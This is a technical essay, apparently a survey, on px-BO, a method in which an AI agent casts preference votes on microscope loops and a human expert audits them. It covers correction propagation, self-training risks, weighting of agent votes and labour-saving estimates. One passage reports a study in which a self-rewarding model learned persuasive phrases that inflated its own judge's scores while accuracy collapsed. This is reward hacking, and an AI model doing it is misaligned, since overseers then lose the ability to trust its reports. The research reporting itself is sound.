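When an expert overturns a vote in px-BO, utilities can change even for loops she wasn't looking at. Suppose there are only two items, A and B, with no prior, and A has won three of their four votes. The fitted gap between their utilities is the logarithm of the ratio of wins, ln(3/1) = 1.10, which gives A a 75% chance of winning the next vote. If the expert overturns one of A's wins, the record becomes 2 to 2, the gap falls to zero and A's chance falls to 50%. If she instead keeps the old votes and adds a new one for B, the record becomes 3 to 2, the gap is ln(1.5) = 0.41 and A's chance is 60%.

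Overturning a vote for A does more than adding a vote for B because it also takes a win from A. In this record, it takes two added votes for B to match one reversal. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) writes the two operations as separate changes to the penalty that the fit minimises. With the penalty used here, −log P for each vote, reversing a vote for A adds exactly the gap, uA − uB, which pushes the gap down with a constant force of 1. A new vote for B pushes with a force equal to A's predicted chance of winning, 0.75 in the example. At 50 to 50, a reversal therefore moves the gap about twice as far as an added vote (0.040 against 0.020). At 99 to 1 the two are nearly the same (0.70 against 0.69), because a win predicted with near certainty has little effect on the fit, so removing it changes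 little.

Without a prior, the best-fitting gap for a 4 to 0 record is infinite, and overturning one vote would reduce it to 1.10. With Newman's prior, overturning one vote reduces the gap from 2.02 to 0.84 and A's chance of winning from 88% to 70%.

A penalty on the squares of the utilities also keeps the gap finite. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such a penalty the best fit is unique, and that editing votes moves the utilities by at most a constant times the number of votes edited. A stronger penalty makes the constant smaller, which limits the damage from a mistaken correction but also weakens the effect of a correct one.

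### How a correction spreads

Suppose A has beaten B by 3 votes to 1, B has beaten C by 3 to 1, and nobody has compared A with C. The model multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1, which gives A a 90% chance of beating C. If the expert overturns one of the votes for A over B, A and B are tied at 2 to 2, and A's odds against C fall to 3 to 1. A's chance of beating C drops to 75%, although the expert has said nothing about C.

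Direct votes on A and C reduce this effect. Suppose the record also contained four such votes, three of them for A. No set of utilities can match the vote shares for all three pairs exactly, and the best fit gives A an 82% chance against C. Overturning the same vote lowers that to 75%, a fall of 7 points instead of 15. The change also raises B's chance against C from 68% to 75%.

The spread helps when the agent misjudged an item and not just a pair. If the agent overrated A because it matched A with the wrong stand-in, its other predictions about A are wrong for the same reason, and one reversal improves them all. But an expert's mistake spreads in the same way, and if nobody has voted on A and C, nothing in the record contradicts the resulting error about that pair. A reversal can also cause such errors if the expert's reason applied only to the pair she reversed. A new loop in px-BO is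 especially vulnerable because it enters the record with only three votes, one of them against the current best. If the expert wrongly reverses that vote, the new loop may move to the top of the ranking.

A long record doesn't always protect against this. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a Bradley-Terry ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, removing 2 votes out of 57,477 was enough. In both votes, the runner-up, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a chatbot ranked below fortieth. An upset like this has a large effect on the fitted scores because the model gave it such a low probability. Most single votes matter far less, since Huang and colleagues were looking for the worst case and rankings are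 most fragile when the leaders are nearly level. On MT-bench, where expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 votes out of 3,355. These tests only removed votes, while a reversal also adds one for the other side.

Software can sometimes find reversed votes by looking for comparisons that don't fit the rest. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Uma Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) shows that an adversary who flips comparisons can put a constant fraction of all pairs in the wrong order. It also gives a method that provably recovers the ranking if the flips are sparse enough. For a Bradley-Terry record, however, its condition doesn't allow even one corrupted pair per item unless there are more than about a thousand items. A px-BO search ends with 60 loops, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although the method might still work.

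### When the agent generalises from features

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues prove that if an agent stores a separate utility for each item, overturning a comparison in an item's favour never lowers that item's utility. If the agent instead calculates utilities from the items' features, the item's utility can fall. Their counterexample can be adapted to the microscopist's loops. Suppose the agent multiplies a loop's area by a weight of 0.5. The left loop has an area of 2 and the right loop an area of 1, so their utilities are 1.0 and 0.5. The expert overturns a vote for the left loop because the right one is cleaner. The agent has no measure of noise, so it can fit her correction only by lowering the weight, say to 0.2, which also lowers the right loop's utility to 0.2.

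The gap between the loops shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, as it should. But the right loop's utility also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2. If a third loop has a utility of 0.3 from some other feature, the expert's vote for the right loop has moved the right loop below the third one in the ranking.

In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed the same thing in six Llama language models, where training on a preferred answer sometimes lowered its score. The gap between the two items' scores moves in the expected direction more reliably. When utilities are weighted sums of features, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues prove that a reversal never moves the gap the wrong way. For neural networks, Bareilles and colleagues prove this only for very small changes in the weight of a vote, so a full reversal in a short record may fall outside the guarantee. An expert who corrects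 such an agent should check both items' scores afterwards, especially if she overturned the vote to promote one of them.

### When the agent trains on its own votes

In px-BO, the agent's votes also enter the record before anyone has audited them, and Biswas and colleagues don't describe weighting them differently from the expert's. With the earlier record of 3 to 1, the agent gives A a 75% chance and therefore votes for A. The record becomes 4 to 1 and the prediction rises to 80%, although nobody has looked at either item again. After ten such votes, the record is 13 to 1 and the prediction is 93%. Overturning one vote now lowers the prediction only to 86%, whereas at the start it lowered it from 75% to 50%.

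The false confidence comes from rounding a 75% prediction up to a whole vote. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues prove that a new comparison leaves the gap unchanged only if it equals the average result the model already predicted. Adding three-quarters of a vote for A and a quarter for B to a record of 3 to 1 would make it 3.75 to 1.25, which is still three to one. An agent that recorded its votes as fractions like these would learn nothing from them, but they would not make it falsely confident either.

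px-BO rarely votes twice on the same pair, but an error can pass from loop to loop. If loop 15 gets too low a utility because of a poor stand-in, and loop 22 then takes loop 15 as its own stand-in, the agent will undervalue loop 22 as well. Frequent audits limit this. With an audit after every 15 agent votes, the record grows from 20 votes to 170 but never contains more than 15 that the expert hasn't seen.

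Language models that train on their own judgements can get worse without audits. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) had two small models each write five answers to a question, rank them, and train to prefer the top answer to the bottom one. Llama-2's average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and 40.1% after two. When a separate reward model ranked the answers, with help from the correct answers to the tasks, accuracy rose to 59.4%. Llama-3's accuracy barely changed when it trained on its own rankings, going from 80.2% to 80.7%.

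Wang and colleagues blame labels that force a firm choice between answers of similar quality. They compare the model's ranking with the one its previous version would have given, and soften the labels when the two disagree. With this change, Llama-2 finished at 50.5% and Llama-3 at 83.4%. This prevented the collapse, but Llama-2 still finished far below the version with outside rankings.

A decline can also follow a long period of success. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics without showing it the answers. The reward was the model's own estimate of the probability that its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the model was trained with the true answers. When they continued training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned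 to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which raised its estimate when judging its own solutions. Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the collapse, but including the true answer in the judge's instructions for 1% of the problems largely prevented it.

This experiment is an imperfect guide to px-BO. The language model wrote the solutions it judged, so it could learn to write persuasive ones, whereas px-BO's agent can't alter the loops that a film produces. Accuracy also declined under some judges that were never retrained, so a judge training on its own verdicts was not the only cause. Two findings should still apply to px-BO, namely that an agent's rising confidence is no evidence that it is right and that a few trusted answers can help a lot.

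Self-training can also stall. Xu and colleagues ran their labelling system for five rounds without human corrections, and its agreement with human preferences rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% on dialogue and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries. The system's errors neither multiplied nor were corrected, as one would expect when nothing new enters the record.

### Keeping expert and agent votes apart

The simplest safeguard is to record who cast each vote, because every other remedy depends on it. Suppose the expert has voted on a pair four times, once for A and three times for B, and the agent has added eight unaudited votes for A. The fitted prediction depends almost entirely on how much an agent vote counts:

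| Weight of each agent vote | Total for A | Total for B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

With equal weights, the agent's votes outweigh the expert's on her own preferences. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) warns of this problem in training image generators, where the model can drift towards a synthetic labeller's preferences if developers treat its labels as human ones. Counting each expert vote four times would also give 50% in the table, but four votes would then count as sixteen, so a prior would have less influence than it should.

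*ABC-Align* gives a formula for how far to trust the expert over the agent at each training step. Training should remove a share B² / (B² + S/n) of the agent's bias, where B is the size of the agent's systematic error, n is the number of expert labels, and S is the variation in those labels that the agent's labels cannot predict. If B² is a twentieth of S, the best share is 50% with 20 expert labels and 90% with 180. Removing all of the bias with only 20 labels would make the result depend too much on chance variation in those labels, and no number of extra agent labels would fix that.

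Xu and colleagues took a more direct approach, repeating each human label four times in the training data and leaving out the AI labels that looked least reliable. After five rounds, agreement with human preferences was 87.7% on dialogue and 83.7% on summaries. With the same number of human labels but no repetition or filtering, agreement was only about 76% on both, hardly better than with no human labels. In a separate test, using one or eight copies of each label worked less well than using four, and eight copies made the model fit the particular examples too closely. Xu and colleagues advise starting with more copies and reducing them as human labels accumulate. This is compatible with the formula from *ABC-Align*, since a larger set of human labels has a larger share of the influence even without extra copies.

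Leaving agent votes out of the fit until the expert has audited them prevents the agent from learning from its own unchecked guesses. In px-BO, though, a new loop would then have no votes until the next audit, so the search would choose several more points without learning anything from that loop. A compromise would be to fit the Bradley-Terry model twice, once with every vote to guide the search, and once with only the votes that the expert had cast or audited, to supply the agent's stand-ins and their utilities. With so few loops, the second fit would take almost no computation, but the agent would have fewer stand-ins to choose from, so some matches would be worse.

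The agent could also vote again after each audit, so that old mistakes don't stay in the record. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, trains its first reward model on human labels alone. In later rounds it adds machine labels with a separate weight, and uses only the human labels to calibrate how much it relies on the model's scores. At the end of each round it replaces every machine label and restarts the reward model from random values. Restarting takes very little compute for a table of 60 utilities but a lot for a large language model.

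*ConsistRM* (2026) instead averages the labels a model gave each item in earlier rounds. If the labels keep changing, the average ends up near the middle, which is a useful sign of inconsistency. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the average is as wrong as any single label.

The record should also keep the agent's original vote when the expert overturns it. px-BO swaps the two items in place, which erases the original vote. Storing it takes little space, and a formula like *ABC-Align*'s can't estimate the agent's bias without comparing the agent's votes with the expert's decisions on the same pairs. But the original vote must not count in the fit. If a program kept it active and added the correction as a new vote, a record of 3 to 1 would become 3 to 2 instead of 2 to 2.

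With the original vote on file, the expert can undo a correction she regrets, or refit the model without it to see whether the current best loop depends on that one decision. Restoring the vote doesn't fully undo the correction, because the correction also changed the utilities that the agent used for its later votes, and those votes remain in the data. To find the affected votes and have the agent cast them again, the system needs a record of when the agent cast each vote and which corrections the fit included at the time.

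## How much expert labour does it save?

The correction rate averaged between 16% and 25% in each of px-BO's four audited searches on real loops. Biswas and colleagues ran two searches on each dataset, auditing after every 15 agent votes in one and every 30 in the other. The rate started high, when the agent had only 20 expert votes to learn from, but soon fell below 10–20% in most audits. It spiked when unusual or better loops appeared, most often in one search on the second dataset.

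Some of the spikes may be due to chance. If an agent were wrong on one vote in five throughout, about one in six 15-vote audits would show a correction rate of 7% or less, and another one in six would show 33% or more. The three votes on a new loop also share a stand-in, so they tend to be wrong together, which makes the rate vary even more.

Biswas and colleagues conclude from these averages that px-BO reduced human voting by at least 75%. This counts only the overturned votes as work. But the audits covered every agent vote, so the expert still had to judge all 150, although she had to enter fewer votes herself.

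Even as a count of entries, 75% is a little high, because it leaves out the 20 votes she cast at the start. With a correction rate of 25%, she enters about 58 votes and corrections instead of 170, a reduction of 66%, and with a rate of 16% the reduction is 74%. By the same way of counting, an agent that tossed a coin would appear to save 50%, since half its votes would be right by luck.

### Making, checking and reversing a vote

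An estimate of the labour saved needs three separate costs: the time to make a vote (v), to check one (c) and to reverse one (r). If the expert overturns a share p of the agent's votes, a full audit costs c + p × r per vote. It saves time only if

c + p × r < v

Biswas and colleagues don't report how long their expert took, so this example assumes 10 seconds to make a vote, 6 to check one and 2 to reverse one. It also assumes that the agent gets a quarter of its 150 votes wrong and that the expert catches every error in the votes she checks.

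| Arrangement | Votes the expert reads | Expert time | Wrong votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert makes every vote | 150 | 1,500 seconds | 0 |
| Expert audits every agent vote | 150 | 975 seconds | 0 |
| Expert audits a random fifth | 30 | 195 seconds | about 30 |

The full audit saves 35% of the expert's labour, less than half of what the 75% claim suggests. The saving depends much more on how quickly she can check a vote than on how often the agent is right. With a correction rate of 16% the saving is 37%, and with a perfect agent it is only 40%, because she still spends 6 seconds on each vote. To save 75% at a correction rate of 25%, she would have to check each vote in 2 seconds.

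Interruptions could matter as much as votes. If the expert votes in every round, the search interrupts her 50 times, but with an audit every 15 votes it interrupts her only ten times. If she needs 30 seconds to get back into the task each time, she would spend 3,000 seconds in total voting in every round and 1,275 seconds auditing, a saving of 57%. Auditing every 30 votes would reduce her time to 1,125 seconds, but wrong votes would affect the search for longer before she saw them. On a live microscope, px-BO's most useful saving may be the long stretches in which nobody needs her, which a count of votes doesn't measure.

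### How long does checking take?

The closest measurements come from annotation, where people either label material from scratch or correct a machine's draft. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) asked 18 people to mark and label events in videos. They averaged 190 seconds per video from scratch and 146 seconds with AI suggestions, a saving of 23%, although more than a quarter of them were no faster with the suggestions. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), experts extracting information from medical text saved about as much, taking 12.0 minutes instead of 16.2. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), analysing the grammar of sentences from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a parser's output, which implies a saving of about 40%.

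Other results fall well outside this range. *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018) reported an average of 7.3 minutes per note with a tool that drafted the annotations and 8.3 minutes with one that did not. The difference was small enough to be chance, and the tools also had different interfaces. By contrast, materials scientists labelling microscope images of steel saved 78% of their time on average in *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026). They had to outline regions with complicated boundaries, and most of that outlining was already done in the draft.

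The expert votes by pressing a key, without drawing anything, so she spends nearly all her time looking at the two loops and deciding which she prefers. She has to do the same to check a vote properly, so assuming 6 seconds for a check and 10 for a fresh vote may be optimistic. If a check took 9 seconds, the full audit would save only 5%.

The expert could check much faster by looking only for obvious errors in the agent's choice, but she might then miss others. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this trade-off with an AI reviewer checking business briefs that another AI had drafted. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate. Human experts may behave differently, but an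 audit that gets faster as the expert comes to trust the agent isn't necessarily more efficient.

Votes are easier to correct than most other work that people check, because there are only two answers and an expert who finds a wrong vote already knows the right one. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, estimates the time saved with a similar formula, but there the expert may have to redo the whole task after rejecting a model's attempt. Lijo notes that OpenAI announced models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With the time for reviewing outputs and redoing failures included, the speed-up for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Even if every answer were right, review time would limit it to 3.6 times.

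Experts also get quicker with practice, which can make an agent look more helpful than it is. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes one expert correcting a model's grammatical analysis of medieval inventories from Marseille. The model was retrained after each of nine rounds of about 200 sentences. The expert's time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50, and the share of words he had to correct fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. But the correction rate had levelled off by the fifth round, when a sentence still took 0.85 minutes, so the later gain in speed must have come from something else, such as practice or easier corrections. A fair test of px-BO would therefore alternate fresh votes with audits throughout a search, instead of comparing fresh votes at the start with audits at the end.

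### Leaving some votes unread

The expert can save much more time by leaving some of the agent's votes unread. Auditing a random fifth takes 195 seconds, 87% less than full voting, but leaves about 30 wrong votes among the 120 she never sees. Lijo argues that nobody should report time saved without also reporting the errors that get through, and he proposes dividing the time by the number of errors. Compared with a full audit, the partial one saves 780 seconds and lets through about 30 more errors, or about 26 seconds saved per error. The partial audit is the better choice if preventing a wrong vote is worth less than 26 seconds of the expert's time.

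The same threshold follows from a single vote. Checking costs c + p × r on average and prevents an expected loss of p × L, where L is the cost of leaving a wrong vote in the record. Checking is therefore worthwhile if

L > c / p + r

With p at 25%, this again gives 26 seconds. If the agent's error rate fell to 5%, the threshold would rise to 122 seconds, because the expert would read 20 votes for each error she found.

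How much time a wrong vote wastes depends on the experiment. In the live test of BOARS, px-BO's predecessor, each measurement took about 16 seconds, so an error that wasted one measurement would lose less than 26 seconds, and an error that wasted two would lose more. This comparison treats a second of microscope time as equal to a second of the expert's. In battery research, making and testing a prototype cell takes at least a week. Even a 1% chance of wasting one means losing about 1.7 hours on average, so an expert should check any vote that might affect which cell comes next.

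Random sampling is also a crude way to choose which comparisons to check. RLTHF reported results comparable to full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort, by sending only selected pairs to people for labelling.

The expert needs evidence that the agent is good enough before she stops checking its votes altogether, and collecting that evidence takes work. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to calculate how many votes she would have to check. To be 95% confident that the agent is wrong on less than 5% of its votes, she would have to check 59 randomly chosen votes and find no errors. For an error rate below 1%, she would need 299, which is twice as many votes as px-BO's agent casts in a whole search. The rule also assumes that future votes will be like the ones she checked, but px-BO's search keeps moving to new parts of the film.

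### A guarantee that the questions become rarer

The system can instead decide when it needs the expert. *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of expert labels per step then falls towards zero. The paper calls this a handover guarantee.

Their algorithm, COBOL, searches for the experiment with the best measured result, such as the battery electrolyte that conducts ions best. The expert accepts or rejects proposed experiments before anyone runs them, rather than comparing results. COBOL fits one model to the measurements and another to her answers. At each step it picks two candidates, one based on the measurements alone and one that also takes her answers into account. It drops the second candidate if the measurements suggest that it can't be the best, or if the first is more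 than three times as uncertain, so that testing it would provide much more information. Otherwise, COBOL calculates the range of opinions about the second candidate that would fit the expert's earlier answers. It asks her if the range is wide, and runs the experiment without asking if the range is narrow.

Each answer narrows the range for similar experiments, so COBOL consults the expert less often over time. In the simplest case, where the expert's opinion is a linear function of the settings, the proven limit on the total number of questions over T steps is (ln T)³ times an unknown constant. If that constant were 1, the limit would be 98 questions in the first 100 steps and 781 in the first 10,000, or about one every 13 steps.

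The guarantee is much weaker for more flexible models of opinion. Xu, Adachi and colleagues used one in their experiments, for which the power is 3(d + 1) instead of 3, where d is the number of settings. Their battery problems had three settings, so the power is 12. With a constant of 1, the limit would exceed one question per step until about 10²⁰ steps. A 50-round search can't rely on this guarantee, so the practical evidence has to come from the experiments.

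The results are encouraging. On most of the artificial test problems, COBOL stopped requesting expert input within 200 steps, although on one with five settings it was still requesting input at the end. On the battery problems it stopped partway through, while the competing methods continued. Four battery experts took part, but each only labelled 50 random points beforehand, and a model fitted to those labels answered the questions during the searches. Unlike the model, a real expert might have got tired or changed her mind.

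The proof assumes that the expert's opinion stays fixed over time and varies smoothly between experiments, so that similar experiments get similar answers. It treats her inconsistencies as random slips. Xu, Adachi and colleagues also simulated an expert whose accuracy improved during the search. To keep up with her, they tried a version of COBOL that kept only her five most recent answers. This version required far more questions and found only slightly better results.

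A system may also ask fewer questions without having learned the expert's judgement. COBOL asks less when her advice is unreliable, because it falls back on the measurements. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) reduces the expert's influence on a fixed schedule, however good her advice is. Both approaches make sense when the expert is helping to reach a goal that an instrument can measure. In px-BO her preference is the goal, so if the system stopped using her input before it had learned that preference, it would have nothing else to optimise.

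### When the labour can approach zero

An agent can take over most of the work if the expert's taste is stable and new items resemble old ones. Pizzorno's inventories nearly meet these conditions. Notaries described household goods in set phrases, and the ten most common sentence patterns account for 44% of all sentences. Even so, the correction rate never fell below 14%. Pizzorno attributes the remaining corrections partly to ambiguous passages, and he estimates that a second expert might have decided about a third of the final model's errors differently. More corrections won't settle such cases, though clearer guidelines might.

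Experts who stop when the correction rate plateaus, as Pizzorno suggests, can stop too early. In his own results, the rate was flat by the fifth round, but the model's accuracy at linking words, measured on a separate set of sentences, rose from 72% after that round to 92% after the eighth. An expert who had stopped at the plateau would have missed most of this improvement, though some of it may not be due to the corrections, because Pizzorno also rebuilt another component of the model just before the two largest jumps.

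px-BO's search is a harder case because it looks for loops better than any seen so far. Barring ties, its agent votes the wrong way every time the search finds a new best loop, because it can't favour a new loop over the current best. A search that finds ten of them needs at least ten corrections, even if every other vote is right. The labour could fall much further in routine work, such as searching a second film of the same material for the same kind of loop. The agent could start with the loops and votes from the first film, and the expert might need to check only a small sample. If she then decided that symmetry mattered more than noise, many of the old votes would be wrong, and she would have to start voting again.

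## Which comparisons should the expert check?

In px-BO, the expert reads every agent vote in batches, so an error stays in the record only if she overlooks it. If she has time to read only some of the votes, she needs a rule for choosing them, and that rule determines which errors remain.

Suppose an agent has cast 500 votes. It was unsure about 100 of them and got 40 of those wrong. It was confident about the other 400 and got 20 wrong. If the expert recognises every error she reads, four possible rules give these results:

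| Votes she checks | Number of checks | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 500 | 60 | 0 |
| A random sample | 100 | about 12 | about 48 |
| The unsure votes | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 unsure votes and 20 random confident ones | 100 | about 33 | about 27 |

Checking the unsure votes finds more than three times as many errors as checking the same number at random. But it misses the 20 confident errors, and repeating the audit won't find them because the same rule will exclude them again. The example also assumes that the agent is wrong eight times as often when it is unsure, but real agents' confidence is often less informative than that.

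### Checking the votes the agent is least sure of

px-BO's agent has a ready measure of confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability behind each vote. In the earlier example with loop 15, it was least sure about the vote against loop 9, and that vote was right. The vote the expert overturned was the one against the current best, where the agent was 75% confident. Its confidence would have been the same however poor a stand-in loop 4 was.

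A better rule for px-BO would be for the expert to check only the votes that compare a loop with the current best. Each round has one such vote, so she would read 50 votes instead of 150. She would still catch every new best loop, which the agent can't identify by itself, but errors in the other 100 votes would still distort the utilities.

An LLM judge's confidence can also mislead. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared ways of measuring it on pairs of answers that people had already judged. Its main test is equivalent to checking how often a randomly chosen correct vote has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the judges stated their confidence as a number, this happened 45% to 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The probability that the judge assigned to its chosen answer did better, at 66% to 80%. Asking twice, with the answers in opposite orders,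 and averaging the probabilities raised this to between 69% and 82%. If a judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first but 25% when it comes second, its vote depends mostly on the order, and averaging lowers its confidence to 60%.

### Setting a threshold for trust

An expert can set the share of errors she will tolerate among the votes she doesn't read, rather than the number of checks. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed how to turn such a limit into a confidence threshold.

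The method needs pairs that people have already labelled, usually 500 in the tests. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs above it. From that count it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, with 90% confidence. It then lowers the threshold in steps and stops when the limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10%. At one threshold, 200 pairs qualify and the judge is wrong on 12 (6%). The upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At the next, 260 pairs qualify and the judge is wrong on 20 (7.7%). The upper limit is now 10.3%, so the method keeps the previous threshold.

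To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times with different sets of example choices, to simulate different annotators, and averaged the answers. If confidence was below the threshold, the pair went to a more expensive judge with its own threshold. If no judge was confident enough, the pair remained undecided, and an expert could decide it instead.

The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting every GPT-4 vote with a confidence of at least 90% decided 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42% of the splits.

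SCOPE is a successor with a weaker guarantee, that the error rate will stay below the target on average over many labelled sets. With a 10% target, each correct vote above the threshold adds 0.1 points, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. Nine errors in 100 votes would just pass. Jung and colleagues' method would reject the same votes, because its upper limit on the error rate would be about 14%. In Badshah and colleagues' main tests with this target, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted votes were wrong.

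The number of votes left for the expert depends heavily on the judge and the material. With the 10% target, SCOPE accepted 25% to 54% of votes on MT-bench and 59% to 98% on RewardBench, another set of human preferences. With a 5% target on MT-bench, it accepted 7% of the largest judge's votes and 2% of the smallest's, so an expert would have had to decide nearly every comparison.

Lowering the threshold in steps works best if agreement with people falls steadily as the judge's confidence falls. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that agreement doesn't always fall this way with GPT-4, even when simulated annotators supply the confidence. They trained a separate model to rank the votes people agreed with above the ones they didn't, and this method met the target agreement more often. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM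 Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee from pairs to larger sets of candidates.

The undecided pairs also tend to be hard for people. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs that Jung and colleagues' system decided, compared with 81.5% on the pairs it left undecided. An expert who receives only the undecided pairs will therefore see many close calls, where her answer may vary from day to day.

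The guarantees also require future votes to resemble the labelled ones. In one test, the labelled pairs and the test pairs came from different chatbots, and Jung and colleagues' method still met its targets in over 90% of runs. px-BO's search may not meet this condition. It also has only 150 agent votes, so labelling 500 pairs to set a threshold would take the expert more work than it saved. The method suits agents that will cast many thousands of votes on similar material.

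### Checking votes that conflict with the rest

RLTHF looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others, rather than relying on the labelling model's confidence. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, first labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the user's criteria. A separate reward model then trains on those labels. For each pair, RLTHF takes the reward model's score for the answer labelled better and subtracts its score for the other. If the two scores are 0.4 and 1.9, the gap is −1.5, so the reward model gives a higher score to the answer labelled worse, even though it was trained on that label. This can happen because the patterns it learns from many labels can outweigh a single odd one.

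RLTHF ranks the pairs by this gap. At the top, the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's labels, which are usually correct. The labels become less accurate further down the ranking. RLTHF finds the two points where the curve of gaps bends sharply, the "elbow" near the top and the "knee" near the bottom, and uses them as rough boundaries between reliable and unreliable labels.

RLTHF assumes that the labels at the very bottom of the ranking are wrong and reverses them automatically. The cut-off mirrors the elbow, so if the elbow is at a gap of +3, RLTHF reverses every label with a gap below −3. People start labelling at that cut-off, where the conflict is still strong but the right answer is less obvious. The next reward model trains on repeated copies of their labels and on the AI labels higher up the ranking. At first RLTHF leaves out a wide band of labels above the knee, then narrows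 that band as the remaining labels improve.

Xu and colleagues ran this cycle on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. After the last round, the final reward model labelled everything. With human labels for 6% of the dialogue dataset (roughly 9,700 labels), accuracy on separate test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the summary dataset (roughly 6,500), it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Either number of labels is small for a company training a language model but far too large for one microscopist.

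For each human label, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy as random selection on dialogue and 5.3 times as much on summaries. The choice of pairs may explain only part of this advantage. Xu and colleagues describe the random version as AI labels with some human labels mixed in, and do not mention repetition or filtering. RLTHF's targeted labels hardly helped without those two steps, so a fairer comparison would apply both steps to the randomly chosen labels too.

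These experiments took RLTHF's "human" labels from the two public datasets instead of asking people for new ones. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed every label that it contradicted, 25% of them on dialogue and 20% on summaries. They used the altered labels as the correct answers throughout, so a system that matched them perfectly would agree with people's original choices on only 75% of the dialogue pairs.

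The researchers altered the labels because both datasets contain many labelling mistakes. A language model trained on the altered dialogue labels also beat a common baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels, although the judge was an LLM. But the alteration probably made the task easier for RLTHF, because both depend on what a reward model can learn. A label that contradicts the general pattern may be a mistake or a real exception that an expert would insist on. The 6–7% figure therefore measures how few labels RLTHF needed to reproduce a cleaned-up standard. It also counts labels instead of time, and pairs with conflicting evidence probably take longer to judge.

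The conflict rule can miss mistakes that the labelling model makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer answer, the reward model would learn to do the same. The wrong labels would then rise to the top of the ranking, while correct labels that favoured a shorter answer would look like conflicts, and RLTHF might reverse some of them automatically. To guard against this, RLTHF has a person review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, sampled from the top of the ranking, before the first round. If the person often disagrees with the labels, the user rewrites the criteria. Xu and colleagues never saw this check fail.

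px-BO couldn't use the conflict rule as it stands. Its agent votes according to its own utilities, so a new vote never contradicts them. The Gaussian process could provide a second opinion, because it predicts a loop's utility from the image patch instead of from a stand-in. If the two estimates were far apart, the expert could check that loop's votes first.

### Predicting which votes the expert would reject

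A system can also learn from the expert's past corrections which votes she is likely to overturn. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with an LLM judge's votes, a few of which people have checked. A reward model converts each pair into a list of numbers describing how the judge's preferred answer differs from the other. A small neural network then learns from the checked votes to estimate the probability that a person would agree with each vote. AURA raises the estimate for uncertain votes that resemble confirmed ones and lowers it for uncertain votes that resemble rejected ones. If the final estimate is below 50%, AURA reverses the vote, even if nobody has checked it.

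AURA scores each unread vote and sends the highest-scoring ones to a person for review. Part of the score is uncertainty, 1 − |2q − 1|, where q is the estimated probability that a person would agree with the vote. This is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0.2 when q is 0.9. A vote also scores higher if the network would learn more from the person's answer, if the vote is unlike those people have already checked, or if AURA has raised its estimate because of similar confirmed votes.

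The results below are for coding questions, averaged over five runs, with people checking just over 3% of the votes:

| Judge | Votes | Votes checked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 101 | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,820 | 97 | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,884 | 279 | 53.7% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 8,240 | 262 | 50.3% | 72.9% |

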